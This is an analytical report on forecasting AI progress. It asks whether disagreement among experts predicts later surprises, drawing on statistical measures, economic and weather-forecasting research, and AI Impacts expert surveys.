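A forecast that goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0% has a movement of 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31. The main advantage of this measure is that it also works for tasks AI hasn't achieved yet. But for a rational forecaster, the expected movement by the time the answer is known is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. That is 0.25 for a question that starts at 50% and only 0.02 for one that starts at 2%. The same expression caps the variance between experts, so questions near 50% allow more disagreement and also produce larger revisions, whether or not disagreement predicts revisions. Real people revise even more. On nearly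 300 geopolitical questions, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified.

Comparing only the first and last forecasts can hide a lot of movement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, moved towards later dates during 2025 and then towards earlier ones in early 2026. The second change moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *AI 2027 Tracker*. A forecast can also drift steadily without any surprise. Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecast that something will happen by a deadline often falls gradually, say from 10% to 9% to 8%, because each uneventful day lowers the chance a little.

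### Measures that contain the spread of the forecasts

Suppose experts' forecasts average 60% for each of two benchmarks, and both scores turn out to be 80%. The experts largely agreed about one benchmark and disagreed about the other.

| | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the pooled distribution | 5 points | 20 points |
| The 20-point miss divided by that standard deviation | 4 | 1 |
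| Average miss to expect if the pooled distribution is exactly right | 4 points | 16 points |

Dividing the miss by the width of the forecast, as is standard in statistics, makes the contested benchmark look a quarter as surprising. The pooled distribution is wide partly because the experts disagreed, so dividing by its width builds in a negative correlation between disagreement and measured surprise. Measuring surprise by where the outcome falls in the pooled distribution has the same problem.

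The raw miss has the opposite fault. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) simulates a forecaster who knows each outcome's exact distribution, and the forecaster's average error still grows as the outcomes become more variable. For a bell curve, the average miss is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives the 4 and 16 points in the table. So if experts disagree more about the more variable outcomes, their disagreement would predict large misses even if the pooled forecasts were flawless.

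Distant milestones make this worse. A task that experts expect in five years can arrive at most five years early, while one they expect in 50 can arrive 45 years early. Experts also usually disagree more about when the distant task will arrive. The log ratio removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all.

A no-change baseline, like the one in the study of price forecasts, is fairer because it doesn't use expert forecasts. Another simple baseline for AI tasks is to assume that last year's trend will continue.

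### Tasks that have not happened yet

Tasks that AI hasn't achieved have no arrival date, but leaving them out of the analysis can make forecasters look too cautious. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI development would occur. Forecasters had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and only two of those had, so they seem, if anything, to have expected too much progress. Counting only the seven questions that had resolved would look like strong evidence of the opposite, because six of them resolved earlier than predicted.

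Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, reproduced the effect with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts still looked too low until every deadline had passed, because the data already included events that came early but not those that were running late. In a real set of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

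Lehmann's remedy for questions with a deadline is to exclude any whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already happened. Asking for probabilities across many dates is better still, because an analyst can then read off the chance of arrival by today. The three answers per milestone in the 2016 survey roughly allow this. For winning at the computer game Angry Birds, the median answers were 2, 4 and 6 years. Levermore judged that AI still couldn't do it 5.5 years after the survey, when the forecast probability was about 80%. We don't know how late the milestone would eventually be, but its log ratio was already −0.46 or lower.

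Statisticians call such incomplete observations censored, and survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, is designed to use them. Lehmann warns that the analogy is imperfect because survival analysis usually follows a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas forecasting questions can be about unrelated events. Distant milestones are also a problem because, for now, they can only surprise us by arriving early. The median forecast for AI writing a New York Times bestseller was 30 years, so until 2046 that milestone can only be an early surprise or unresolved.

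### Early, late, and surprising to whom

Someone watching for dangerous capabilities mainly wants to know which ones will arrive sooner than expected. A signal that predicts large forecasting errors in either direction is less useful, because some of its alarms will be for capabilities that arrive late or not at all.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution for 69 AI questions, with higher positions always meaning faster progress. Across all the questions, the outcomes were spread as evenly as we would expect from unbiased forecasts. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. When progress fell short of the median forecast, it often fell far short, with the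 outcome more likely to be in the bottom tenth of the distribution than between the bottom tenth and the median.

In Dillon's data, the forecasts had no overall bias but were overconfident. Of 16 questions with numerical answers, eight came out on the fast or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slow or safer side. But only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where well-calibrated forecasts would have put about eight. If disagreement had predicted those misses, it would have been a good sign of overconfidence, but it would not have predicted whether progress would be faster or slower than forecast.

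An outcome can also surprise one group and not another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 20.1% chance to the score that AI achieved on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, while subject experts gave it 43.5%. That works out to 2.3 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 1.2 bits for the experts.

In an extreme case, half of the experts give an event a 5% chance and half give it 95%. The average forecast is 50%, so its surprisal is 1 bit whatever happens. But one group will have a surprisal of 4.3 bits and the other 0.07, which average 2.2. The average of the individual surprisals is never lower than the surprisal of the average forecast, and any difference between them comes entirely from disagreement. A study that averaged individual surprisals would therefore find a link between disagreement and surprise that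 came from its own scoring method.

### When it is unclear what happened

All these measures assume that someone can say whether and when AI achieved the task. Levermore judged the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and counted ten as achieved by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine. Depending on the rulings, AI progress was anywhere from a little slower than forecast to much faster.

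Some of the uncertainty comes from vague tasks. Levermore judged that AI could answer open-ended questions well but couldn't yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, and another judge could easily have disagreed. Vagueness can create a false link between expert disagreement and surprise, because it pushes experts' forecasts apart and the judge's reading of the task may make the aggregate forecast look wrong.

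Surprises are also harder to identify because a task can be "feasible" in the survey's sense even if no lab has attempted it. Levermore could only check public demonstrations and allowed a year for building the system, so a result from early 2023, 6.5 years after the survey, counted as feasible at 5.5 years. Labs may also have kept results private, which would make the count of achieved milestones too low. Secrecy affects other forecasts too. The AI Futures Project couldn't determine whether any company had done a larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

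The outcome of a forecasting question sometimes has little to do with what AI can do. Dillon found questions on which performance fell short because apparently nobody had tried, and one where a system met the technical specification but its makers hadn't taken the required step of submitting it to a journal. Another forecast went badly wrong because bitcoin mining had driven up the price of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI.

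Using benchmarks avoids many of these disputes until scores approach the maximum. If experts forecast a score of 92%, AI can beat the forecast by at most 8 points but could fall short by far more, so progress that comes later than forecast looks more surprising than progress that comes earlier. A common alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. It has no maximum, but the AI Futures Project expects it to become harder to measure as AI improves.

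### The measures used in the comparisons

The comparisons below measure surprise differently for different kinds of forecast. For yes-or-no questions with a deadline, they use the surprisal of the outcome under the aggregate forecast, calculated once the deadline has passed. This requires only one probability per question, which is often all that organisers publish. As with disagreement, comparisons of surprisal are fair only between questions with similar aggregate forecasts.

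For milestones with forecast dates, the measure of surprise is the log ratio, signed to distinguish early surprises from late ones. Unachieved milestones stay in the sample, marked "at least this late" if the forecast date has passed and "not yet due" if it hasn't. For benchmark scores and other quantities, the measure is the signed forecast error. Where past data allow, this is compared with the error from assuming no change or a continuing trend.

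Where an outcome falls in the forecast distribution helps show whether forecasts were biased, but it isn't useful for ranking surprises because it depends on how much the experts disagreed, which is the predictor being tested. For questions that won't resolve for years, forecast revisions are only a temporary measure of surprise, because experts can all change their minds and still be wrong.

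## How strong a link to expect, from theory and from other fields

A simple model shows how experts can disagree widely about a task and still be right on average, or agree closely and all be wrong. Suppose each expert's forecast of a benchmark score equals the true outcome plus two errors:

forecast = truth + b + e

Here b is the error that all experts on that task share, and e is the personal error, which differs from expert to expert and averages zero. The spread of the forecasts gives an estimate of s², the variance of the personal errors. We can't estimate b from the spread, because moving every forecast by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

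Averaging n forecasts does the reverse. It keeps all of b, while the personal errors largely cancel. If they are independent of one another:

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

Suppose 100 experts forecast the scores on a reading test and a coding test. On the reading test, their personal errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and they share no error, so their average forecast typically misses by √(0 + 100/100) = 1 point. On the coding test, their personal errors have a standard deviation of only 2 points, but they share an error of 20 points, so their average forecast typically misses by √(400 + 4/100), or about 20 points. The average forecast misses by about 20 times as much on the coding test, even though the experts disagree only a fifth as much about it.

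With this many experts, nearly all of any large miss is shared error. Disagreement can therefore warn of a surprise only if shared error tends to be large on tasks where personal errors are large. That is the case under the thin-knowledge hunch but not under the blind-spot hunch. Even if shared and personal errors do rise together, the spread of the forecasts doesn't show whether b is positive or negative, so we can't use it to predict whether a surprise will be early or late.

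### Why diversity does not make a forecast accurate

Scott Page, a social scientist, made a related piece of algebra famous in *The Difference* (2007). The diversity prediction theorem holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

If three forecasts are 40%, 40% and 70%, their average is 50%. If the score turns out to be 80%, the squared errors are 1,600, 1,600 and 100, which average 1,100. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, which is 200, leaves 900, the square of the average forecast's 30-point miss.

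More diverse forecasts produce a more accurate average only if the individuals' average error stays the same, and it usually doesn't. People often overlook this condition because the theorem subtracts the variance. If all three people had said 50%, the variance would have been zero, the average individual squared error would have been 900, and the average forecast would still have missed by 30 points. Spreading the forecasts out added 200 to both the average individual squared error and the variance subtracted from it, so the additions cancelled.

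The theorem guarantees that the experts' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their forecasts. So when their forecasts are far apart, we know in advance that many of the experts will be wrong, but not whether their average forecast will be.

It also gives a way to check experts' confidence before any outcome is known. If experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, their average squared error should match that uncertainty, measured as the average variance of their probability distributions. The expected squared error of the average forecast is then uncertainty minus disagreement, so disagreement cannot be larger than uncertainty. On the LEAP panel the two were about equal. If the experts had judged their uncertainty correctly, the panel's average forecast should have almost no error, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that their ranges are too narrow, although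 this is uncertain because it depends on guesses about the tails of their distributions.

When individual forecasters are well calibrated, the pooled distribution has the opposite problem and makes the average forecast look less reliable than it is. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, show that including disagreement worsens this bias.

### How the same disagreement can be a good or a bad sign

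Research on company earnings forecasts helps explain when shared and personal errors should rise together. In *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens (1998) model stock analysts who combine public evidence, which they all see, with private evidence of their own. Mistakes in the public evidence produce shared error because they affect every forecast, while mistakes in the private evidence produce disagreement.

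The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let h be the precision of the public evidence and q the precision of each analyst's private evidence. If analysts give each kind of evidence the weight it deserves, then:

variance of the shared error = h / (h + q)²

disagreement = q / (h + q)²

| | h | q | Variance of the shared error | Disagreement |
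|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Half as much public evidence | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Twice as much private evidence | 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| No private evidence | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Halving the public evidence raises both disagreement and shared error, which fits the thin-knowledge hunch. Doubling the private evidence also raises disagreement, but it lowers shared error because analysts rely less on what everyone else has seen. With no private evidence, the analysts agree perfectly and their shared error is at its largest, which is the extreme case of the blind-spot hunch.

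Whether disagreement predicts more or fewer surprises depends on why experts disagree more about some AI tasks than others. If the reason is that some tasks have fewer published results, disagreement should predict more surprises. If experts disagree more about a task because several of them have each seen different unpublished results, their average forecast may be unusually accurate.

Once a task has resolved, we can also use the model to estimate the shared error. We take the squared error of the average forecast and subtract the disagreement divided by the number of forecasters. The estimate from a single task is too noisy to be much use, so we have to average over many resolved tasks.

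Private evidence can also make disagreement completely uninformative. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) give an example in which the outcome is the sum of two pieces plus unpredictable noise, and each of two forecasters sees only one piece. In the simplest version, the pieces are unrelated and each averages zero, so each forecaster predicts the value of the piece they see. If both pieces are 10, the forecasters agree on 10. If the pieces are 20 and 0, the forecasts are 20 apart. In both cases the average forecast is 10 and the outcome is about 20, so the average misses by about 10.

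When two experts each know a different piece of information about the outcome, their disagreement depends on how much the pieces differ, while the error in their combined forecast depends on the sum of the pieces. Knüppel and Krüger's *Online Appendix for ‘Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool’* (2021) proves that the disagreement and the error are independent if the pieces follow bell curves of equal width and both forecasts count equally. Something similar could happen in AI if one expert knew about a planned increase in computing power and another knew about a better training method. Both would forecast moderate progress, which would be too low.

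### What economists found

Economists have studied disagreement among forecasters for decades, mainly with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Since 1968, respondents have given both single best forecasts and probabilities for ranges of outcomes, so researchers can compare the disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, found that the spread of forecasters' best guesses tends to understate their uncertainty. The two were only weakly correlated, but the study had only 10 to 13 surveys for each forecast horizon. Giordani and Söderlind (2003) studied a longer period and found a much stronger correlation, 0.60 for forecasts made in the first quarter and between 0.46 and 0.68 for the other quarters. They concluded that disagreement was a better proxy for uncertainty than economists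 had thought.

Rich and Tracy (2006) disputed this in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*. They objected that Giordani and Söderlind had fitted a bell curve to each forecaster's probabilities, although many had put all their probability into a few ranges. Using a different method on inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2003, they found that disagreement explained less than 10% of the variation in uncertainty at three of the four forecast horizons, equivalent to a correlation below 0.32.

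However, when Rich and Tracy used entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible ranges, they found a substantial positive link. They had no strong reason to prefer either result. The published version, *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (2010), concludes that there is "little evidence that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty".

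*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) offers an explanation for these mixed results. In its model, uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected variability of future shocks that will affect everyone's forecast. Over short horizons in calm periods, these shocks are small, so disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty. Over long horizons or in unstable conditions, the shocks make up most of the uncertainty. Most AI survey questions concern developments years or decades away in a fast-changing field, so this theory gives little reason to expect a strong link.

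A few observations can also account for most of a correlation. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2015) found a strong link in the Bank of England's survey of forecasters when they included the global financial crisis, but it came largely from the surveys taken as the crisis began.

Disagreement can rise without uncertainty rising, even among the same forecasters predicting the same quantity. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that both rise as inflation climbs above the central bank's target. When inflation falls below the target, forecasters disagree more, but each remains as confident as before.

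As their information gets older, forecasters can disagree less even though they know less. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), forecasters with outdated information move their estimates toward the long-run average. Suppose two forecasters think that something is currently 10 and 6 units above normal, and that a tenth of any deviation from normal fades each quarter. If neither hears any news for ten quarters, their estimates shrink to 3.5 and 2.1, and the difference between them falls from 4 to 1.4. AI experts might converge in the same way on a task that nobody has tested recently, because they would all rely on the same general trend.

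These studies compare disagreement with forecasters' stated uncertainty, not with their actual errors. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) examines errors in forecasts of US economic growth between 1994 and 2025. It sorts the quarters by the spread of growth projections and by an index based on the minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Public measures of uncertainty were higher in quarters when the projections were further apart. But, as the shared-error model would suggest, greater spread did not predict whether growth would be above or below the consensus.

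It is risky to apply these results directly to AI, because AI experts disagree far more, relative to their stated uncertainty, than inflation forecasters do. Rich and Tracy found that uncertainty about inflation was about five times as large as disagreement, so disagreement made up roughly a sixth of the pooled variance, compared with half on the LEAP panel. AI experts may disagree more because they hold such different theories of progress.

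### Why spread works better for weather

The best evidence that spread can be useful comes from weather forecasting. Forecasters run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and sometimes with slightly different physics, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If small changes at the start lead to very different weather, they know the atmosphere is hard to predict that day.

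In an ideal ensemble, the real weather is statistically indistinguishable from one more run of the model. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes two common ways to check this. One is to rank the runs from lowest to highest and note where the real outcome falls. Over many forecasts, it should fall in each position equally often. The other is to compare the average squared error of the ensemble mean with the average variance of the runs.

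This ideal changes the result of the shared-error model. If the real outcome is as far from the centre of the runs as a typical run is, the shared error has the same variance as the personal errors:

expected squared error of the average = s² + s²/n

With 100 runs, a spread of 10 now goes with a typical miss of about 10, and a spread of 2 with a typical miss of about 2. Adding more runs barely reduces the miss, because all the runs share the same error. A good warning signal requires this pattern, in which tasks with more disagreement also have more shared error.

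Real ensembles fall short of this. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, review studies of forecasts from tropical cyclone tracks to rainfall and report that correlations between spread and error generally don't exceed 0.6 to 0.7. The relationship is often much weaker. Some of that weakness is unavoidable because, as the American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* explains, spread estimates the expected size of the error, not the error in an individual case. A forecast with a wide spread can still be right by luck.

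Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, show that spread predicts errors best when it varies a lot from day to day, and when it is unusually large or small. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* reports that day-to-day variation also mattered in two winters of US forecasts. Forecasters learn little from ordinary spread, because the errors they should expect are then close to the historical average.

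Even when an ensemble is perfect, knowing its variance can improve predictions of forecast error only slightly. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect ensemble with 50 runs. Predicting the distribution of each forecast's error from the errors of other forecasts with a similar variance improved the predictions by only 3% compared with using all past errors together. Using the full distribution of the 50 runs improved them by 6%.

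The best measure of spread also depended on the prediction target. For predictions of whether the outcome would fall in the same one of ten ranges as the forecast, variance improved the prediction by 2.5%, while the share of runs in the most popular range improved it by 10%. For AI questions with several possible answers, it may therefore be worth recording how many experts favour the most popular answer as well as the variance.

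### How AI forecasting compares with weather forecasting

AI forecasts meet some of the conditions that make spread useful in weather forecasting. Disagreement can vary a lot, as it did in the LEAP forecasts of AI-assisted work hours, but that variation came from how far ahead the experts were forecasting. A test that compares only tasks with similar horizons will have less variation in disagreement.

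The most important condition is that the real outcome looks like one more expert's forecast. This probably fails for AI, because nobody has designed the population of experts to meet it, and shared reading and question wording can shift all their answers at once. In the 2023 survey, a change of question format doubled the forecast time until human-level AI.

Weather forecasters can correct this kind of error because they get frequent feedback. Grimit and Mass used the previous 14 days of results to correct the bias of each run at each location, and had 129 forecasts to evaluate from a single cool season. AI forecasters may wait years for a question to resolve, and by then the methods for building AI systems may have changed so much that a correction based on earlier forecasts no longer applies.

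It is less clear whether the amount of public evidence varies enough between tasks to make disputed tasks more surprising. Some abilities have years of benchmark results and others have almost none, which should favour a positive link between disagreement and later surprise. If experts have seen different unpublished results, that would weaken or reverse the link.

### The highest correlation we could expect

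Using a model by the meteorologist Houtekamer (1993), we can calculate how well disagreement would predict the size of a miss if it worked perfectly. Let S be the spread of the forecasts for a task, and suppose the miss is S × Z, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spread then correctly describes how large the miss is likely to be, but the actual size also depends on luck.

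Suppose also that S is log-normal across tasks, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and let c be the standard deviation of that logarithm. If the mean of S is m, the mean of S² is m² exp(c²). The average size of Z, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80. These facts give three quantities:

variance of S = m² (exp(c²) − 1)

variance of the size of the miss = m² (exp(c²) − 2/π)

covariance of the two = √(2/π) × m² (exp(c²) − 1)

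The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances. After simplifying, we get:

squared correlation = (2/π)(1 − exp(−c²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−c²))

If c is 0.5, about two-thirds of tasks have a spread between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median, and the correlation is only 0.53. As c grows, the correlation approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the upper limit even for a perfect signal. Grimit and Mass report that c is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for real weather ensembles.

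The ceiling is lower if only early surprises count. The last column shows it, calculated the same way but scoring every late arrival as zero and assuming that early and late misses are equally likely.

| Variation in spread (c) | Highest correlation with the size of the miss | Highest correlation with early misses only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
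| No limit | 0.80 | 0.56 |

These ceilings depend on the measures used, as *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* emphasises. Correlating ranks or logarithms would give somewhat different numbers.

Groups can differ greatly even when the correlation is modest. If c is 0.5, the average miss for the quarter of tasks with the most disagreement would be about 3.6 times that for the quarter with the least. The doubling of average error in *When AI Advisors Agree* corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34 in this model. Anyone deciding which AI capabilities to test may therefore learn more from comparing group averages than from the correlation.

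Disagreement among AI experts is unlikely to track the typical size of the miss perfectly. Suppose that typical size also varies from task to task with c at 0.5, but its logarithm has a correlation of only 0.5 with the logarithm of disagreement. The correlation between disagreement and the actual size of the miss then falls from 0.53 to about 0.25. If the thin-knowledge hunch is broadly right, a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for AI tasks, though the 0.5 correlation behind it is assumed rather than measured.

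Small panels lower the correlation further. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) finds that limited ensemble size distorts the measured link between spread and error even in simulations where the forecasting model is perfect. For AI surveys, this effect should be minor, and is probably smaller than the effect of confusing questions. Even a panel of 24 respondents would lower a correlation of 0.53 only to roughly 0.51.

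### How many tasks a test would need

A weak link takes many tasks to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the link is real. For a correlation r and the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is approximately:

n = 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A study would need about 194 tasks to detect a correlation of 0.2, about 85 to detect 0.3, and about 26 to detect the ceiling of 0.53.

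Most sets of AI forecasts are smaller than that. Even if all 32 milestones from the surveys of AI researchers had resolved, a test using them would have 80% power only if the true correlation were about 0.48 or higher. With the 69 resolved Metaculus questions, the threshold is about 0.33. If the true correlation is 0.3, a test with 32 tasks has less than a 40% chance of detecting it.

The tasks are also not independent. A better language model can bring forward translation, essay writing and programming at the same time, so three early surprises may be a single one. Suppose tasks come in groups of five, and disagreement and surprise each have a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same group. The number of tasks needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 between disagreement and surprise then roughly doubles, to about 170.

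Small tests can also exaggerate a link. With 32 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.2, any significant positive result will overstate it by at least 70%. A measured correlation of zero would not rule out a link, because the 95% interval would run from −0.35 to 0.35 and include the whole range of 0.2 to 0.3 that seems plausible for AI.

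## Checking the link against surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have asked AI experts about many of the same tasks since 2016, and AI can now do a good number of them. The surveys are too small to detect a modest link between disagreement and later surprises, and most of the published results are medians, which hide disagreement. But one survey team published enough detail for a rough test.

### What the four surveys asked and published

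The 32 tasks in the first survey range from folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant to writing a New York Times bestseller. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. AI Impacts also led the surveys of 2022 and 2023. A partly different team ran the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reused 18 of the tasks and added four. All four surveys went to researchers who had published at leading AI and machine-learning conferences, and each respondent forecast only three or four tasks.

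| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Tasks | Answers per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 32 | 24 to 52 |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 22 | about 37 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 32 | at most about 90 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 | about 250 |

(In 2019, 524 people responded, but only 296 gave usable forecasts.)

AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. The date ranges it published for each task therefore combine disagreement between respondents with each respondent's own uncertainty. The 2019 team also fitted individual curves but took the median of their parameters, which reduces the influence of extreme answers.

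Whether a task counts as a surprise can depend on how the survey answers are combined. In the first survey, in 2016, the median forecast for poker was three years among people who named a year. A program called Pluribus beat top professional players in July 2019, about three years after the survey, so the win came on time by that measure. The 2019 team combined the 2016 answers by its own method and got a date of mid-2021, which makes the win two years early.

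We can measure disagreement using *Forecasting AI Progress*, which gives the quartiles for each task of the 2019 answers from respondents who named years. The sample is small, with 11 to 26 people per task.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Levermore scored the 2016 survey's forecasts and counted ten tasks achieved by February 2023, against about nine expected. Of the two versions of this scoring, one gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21, and the other, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), gives 0.19. Neither is presented as a correction of the other, but readers can check the scores using the published forecasts and verdicts.

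Levermore took the probability the experts had given each task of being achieved within 5.5 years of the survey and rounded it to 10%, 50% or 90%. Only poker was at 90%, and its success adds 0.01 to the total error. Seven tasks were at 50%, and each adds 0.25 whether or not it succeeded. The other 24 were at 10%. Six of those succeeded, adding 0.81 each, and 18 did not, adding 0.01 each. The total is 6.80, or 0.21 per task across the 32 tasks. The lower score would fit if Levermore had judged one of the six unexpected successes a failure, but the published verdicts give 0.21.

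Levermore also shuffled the forecasts between tasks at random. The score worsened to 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But this was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one in nine shuffles scores 0.21 or better. Giving every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The rounding puts the experts at some disadvantage, but they seem to have had only a weak sense of which tasks would come first.

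The surprises fell into clear groups. The experts had expected six of the ten achieved tasks to take about ten years:

- transcribing speech in noisy conditions
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining its own moves in a game
- generating video of a scene from a new angle

Four tasks were overdue: the experts had expected that within 5.5 years AI would beat the best StarCraft players, beat the best Angry Birds players, learn Atari games in 20 minutes and fold laundry, but Levermore judged that it could do none of them. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The experts seem to have misjudged whole fields, so the ten tasks may represent only two or three separate surprises.

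Some milestones may have come late because few people worked on them, rather than because they were difficult. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that academic labs, which have less computing power, have won the Angry Birds competition in most years, so perhaps no large company has seriously tried. The organisers instead suggest that deep learning is poorly suited to the game. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the best players.

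### What the width of the 2016 forecasts can tell us

For 2016 we have only the median answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The ratio of the 90% date to the 10% date measures how uncertain a typical respondent was, rather than disagreement between respondents.

The survey can still show whether the tasks experts felt unsure about were the ones that surprised them. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had the same median forecast of ten years, so differences in how far away they seemed can't distort a comparison among them. The average width was 4.2 for the six that AI achieved by February 2023 and 3.4 for the other nine. This fits the idea that experts were less sure about the tasks that arrived early, but most of the difference comes from the Python code task, for which the median answers ran from 3 to 20 years. Without it, the average for the early arrivals falls to 3.7.

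### The mathematics forecasts were wrong by decades

Levermore's verdicts are nearly four years old, and many of the "not yet" ones are surely out of date, most clearly in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to take 35 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and 50 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. Respondents who were asked for probabilities instead gave each a 5% chance of happening within ten years.

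AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after nine years, and OpenAI's agents settled a Millennium Prize Problem after a little over ten. A lab capable of both could very likely match the best Putnam entrants. The theorem task is more debatable because AI must choose the theorems as well as prove them, but a lab that could solve such a hard problem could probably have built a system to do this within a year. If both tasks were feasible by September 2026, the log ratio of forecast to actual waiting time is at least +1.8 for the Putnam and +2.3 for theorems, so the Putnam took less than a third of the forecast time and theorems took at most about a fifth.

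The 2023 survey had an even larger miss, on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without further human input. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the combined forecast as 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks. AI solved such a problem in less than three years, a log ratio of +3.2.

Experts disagreed widely about mathematics in 2019. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 8.5 to 50 years for the Putnam and from 10 to 50 years for theorems. Anyone who treated disagreement as a warning of later surprises would have been right to watch mathematics. That could have been luck, so we also have to check the other tasks.

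### Did the disputed tasks bring the surprises?

This new calculation covers 17 of the 18 tasks that appear in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys. It leaves out Python code, which AI had achieved by February 2023. Each 2019 answer is the date by which a respondent gave AI a 50% chance of achieving the task. The spread is the 75th percentile of these answers divided by the 25th. The log ratio compares their median with the time the task actually took, counted from October 2019.

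We rarely know exactly when a task became possible, so most of the log ratios are upper or lower limits. If Levermore ruled that AI could do a task, the task took at most 3.4 years to become possible. If Levermore ruled "not yet", it took longer than that, and this lower limit holds even if AI has done the task since.

| Task | Middle half of answers (years) | Spread | Median (years) | Outcome | Log ratio |
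|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 8.5–50 | 5.9 | 12.5 | By September 2026 | +0.9 to +1.9 |
| Compose a top-40 song | 3.5–20 | 5.7 | 5.5 | Not by February 2023 | At most +0.7 |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2–10 | 5.0 | 5 | By February 2023 | At least +0.6 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 10–50 | 5.0 | 20 | By September 2026 | +1.5 to +2.6 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2–10 | 5.0 | 3 | Not by February 2023 | At most −0.2 |
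| Work out the laws of a virtual world | 6–30 | 5.0 | 12.5 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.9 |
| Win at Angry Birds | 1.2–5 | 4.2 | 2 | Not by February 2023 | At most −0.8 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 3–12 | 4.0 | 7 | By February 2023 | At least +1.0 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 5–20 | 4.0 | 10 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.6 |
| Write a history essay | 5–20 | 4.0 | 10 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.6 |
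| Fold laundry | 3–10 | 3.3 | 10 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.6 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 4–10 | 2.5 | 9 | Not by February 2023 | At most +1.4 |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2–5 | 2.5 | 4 | March 2020 (disputed) | +3.1 |
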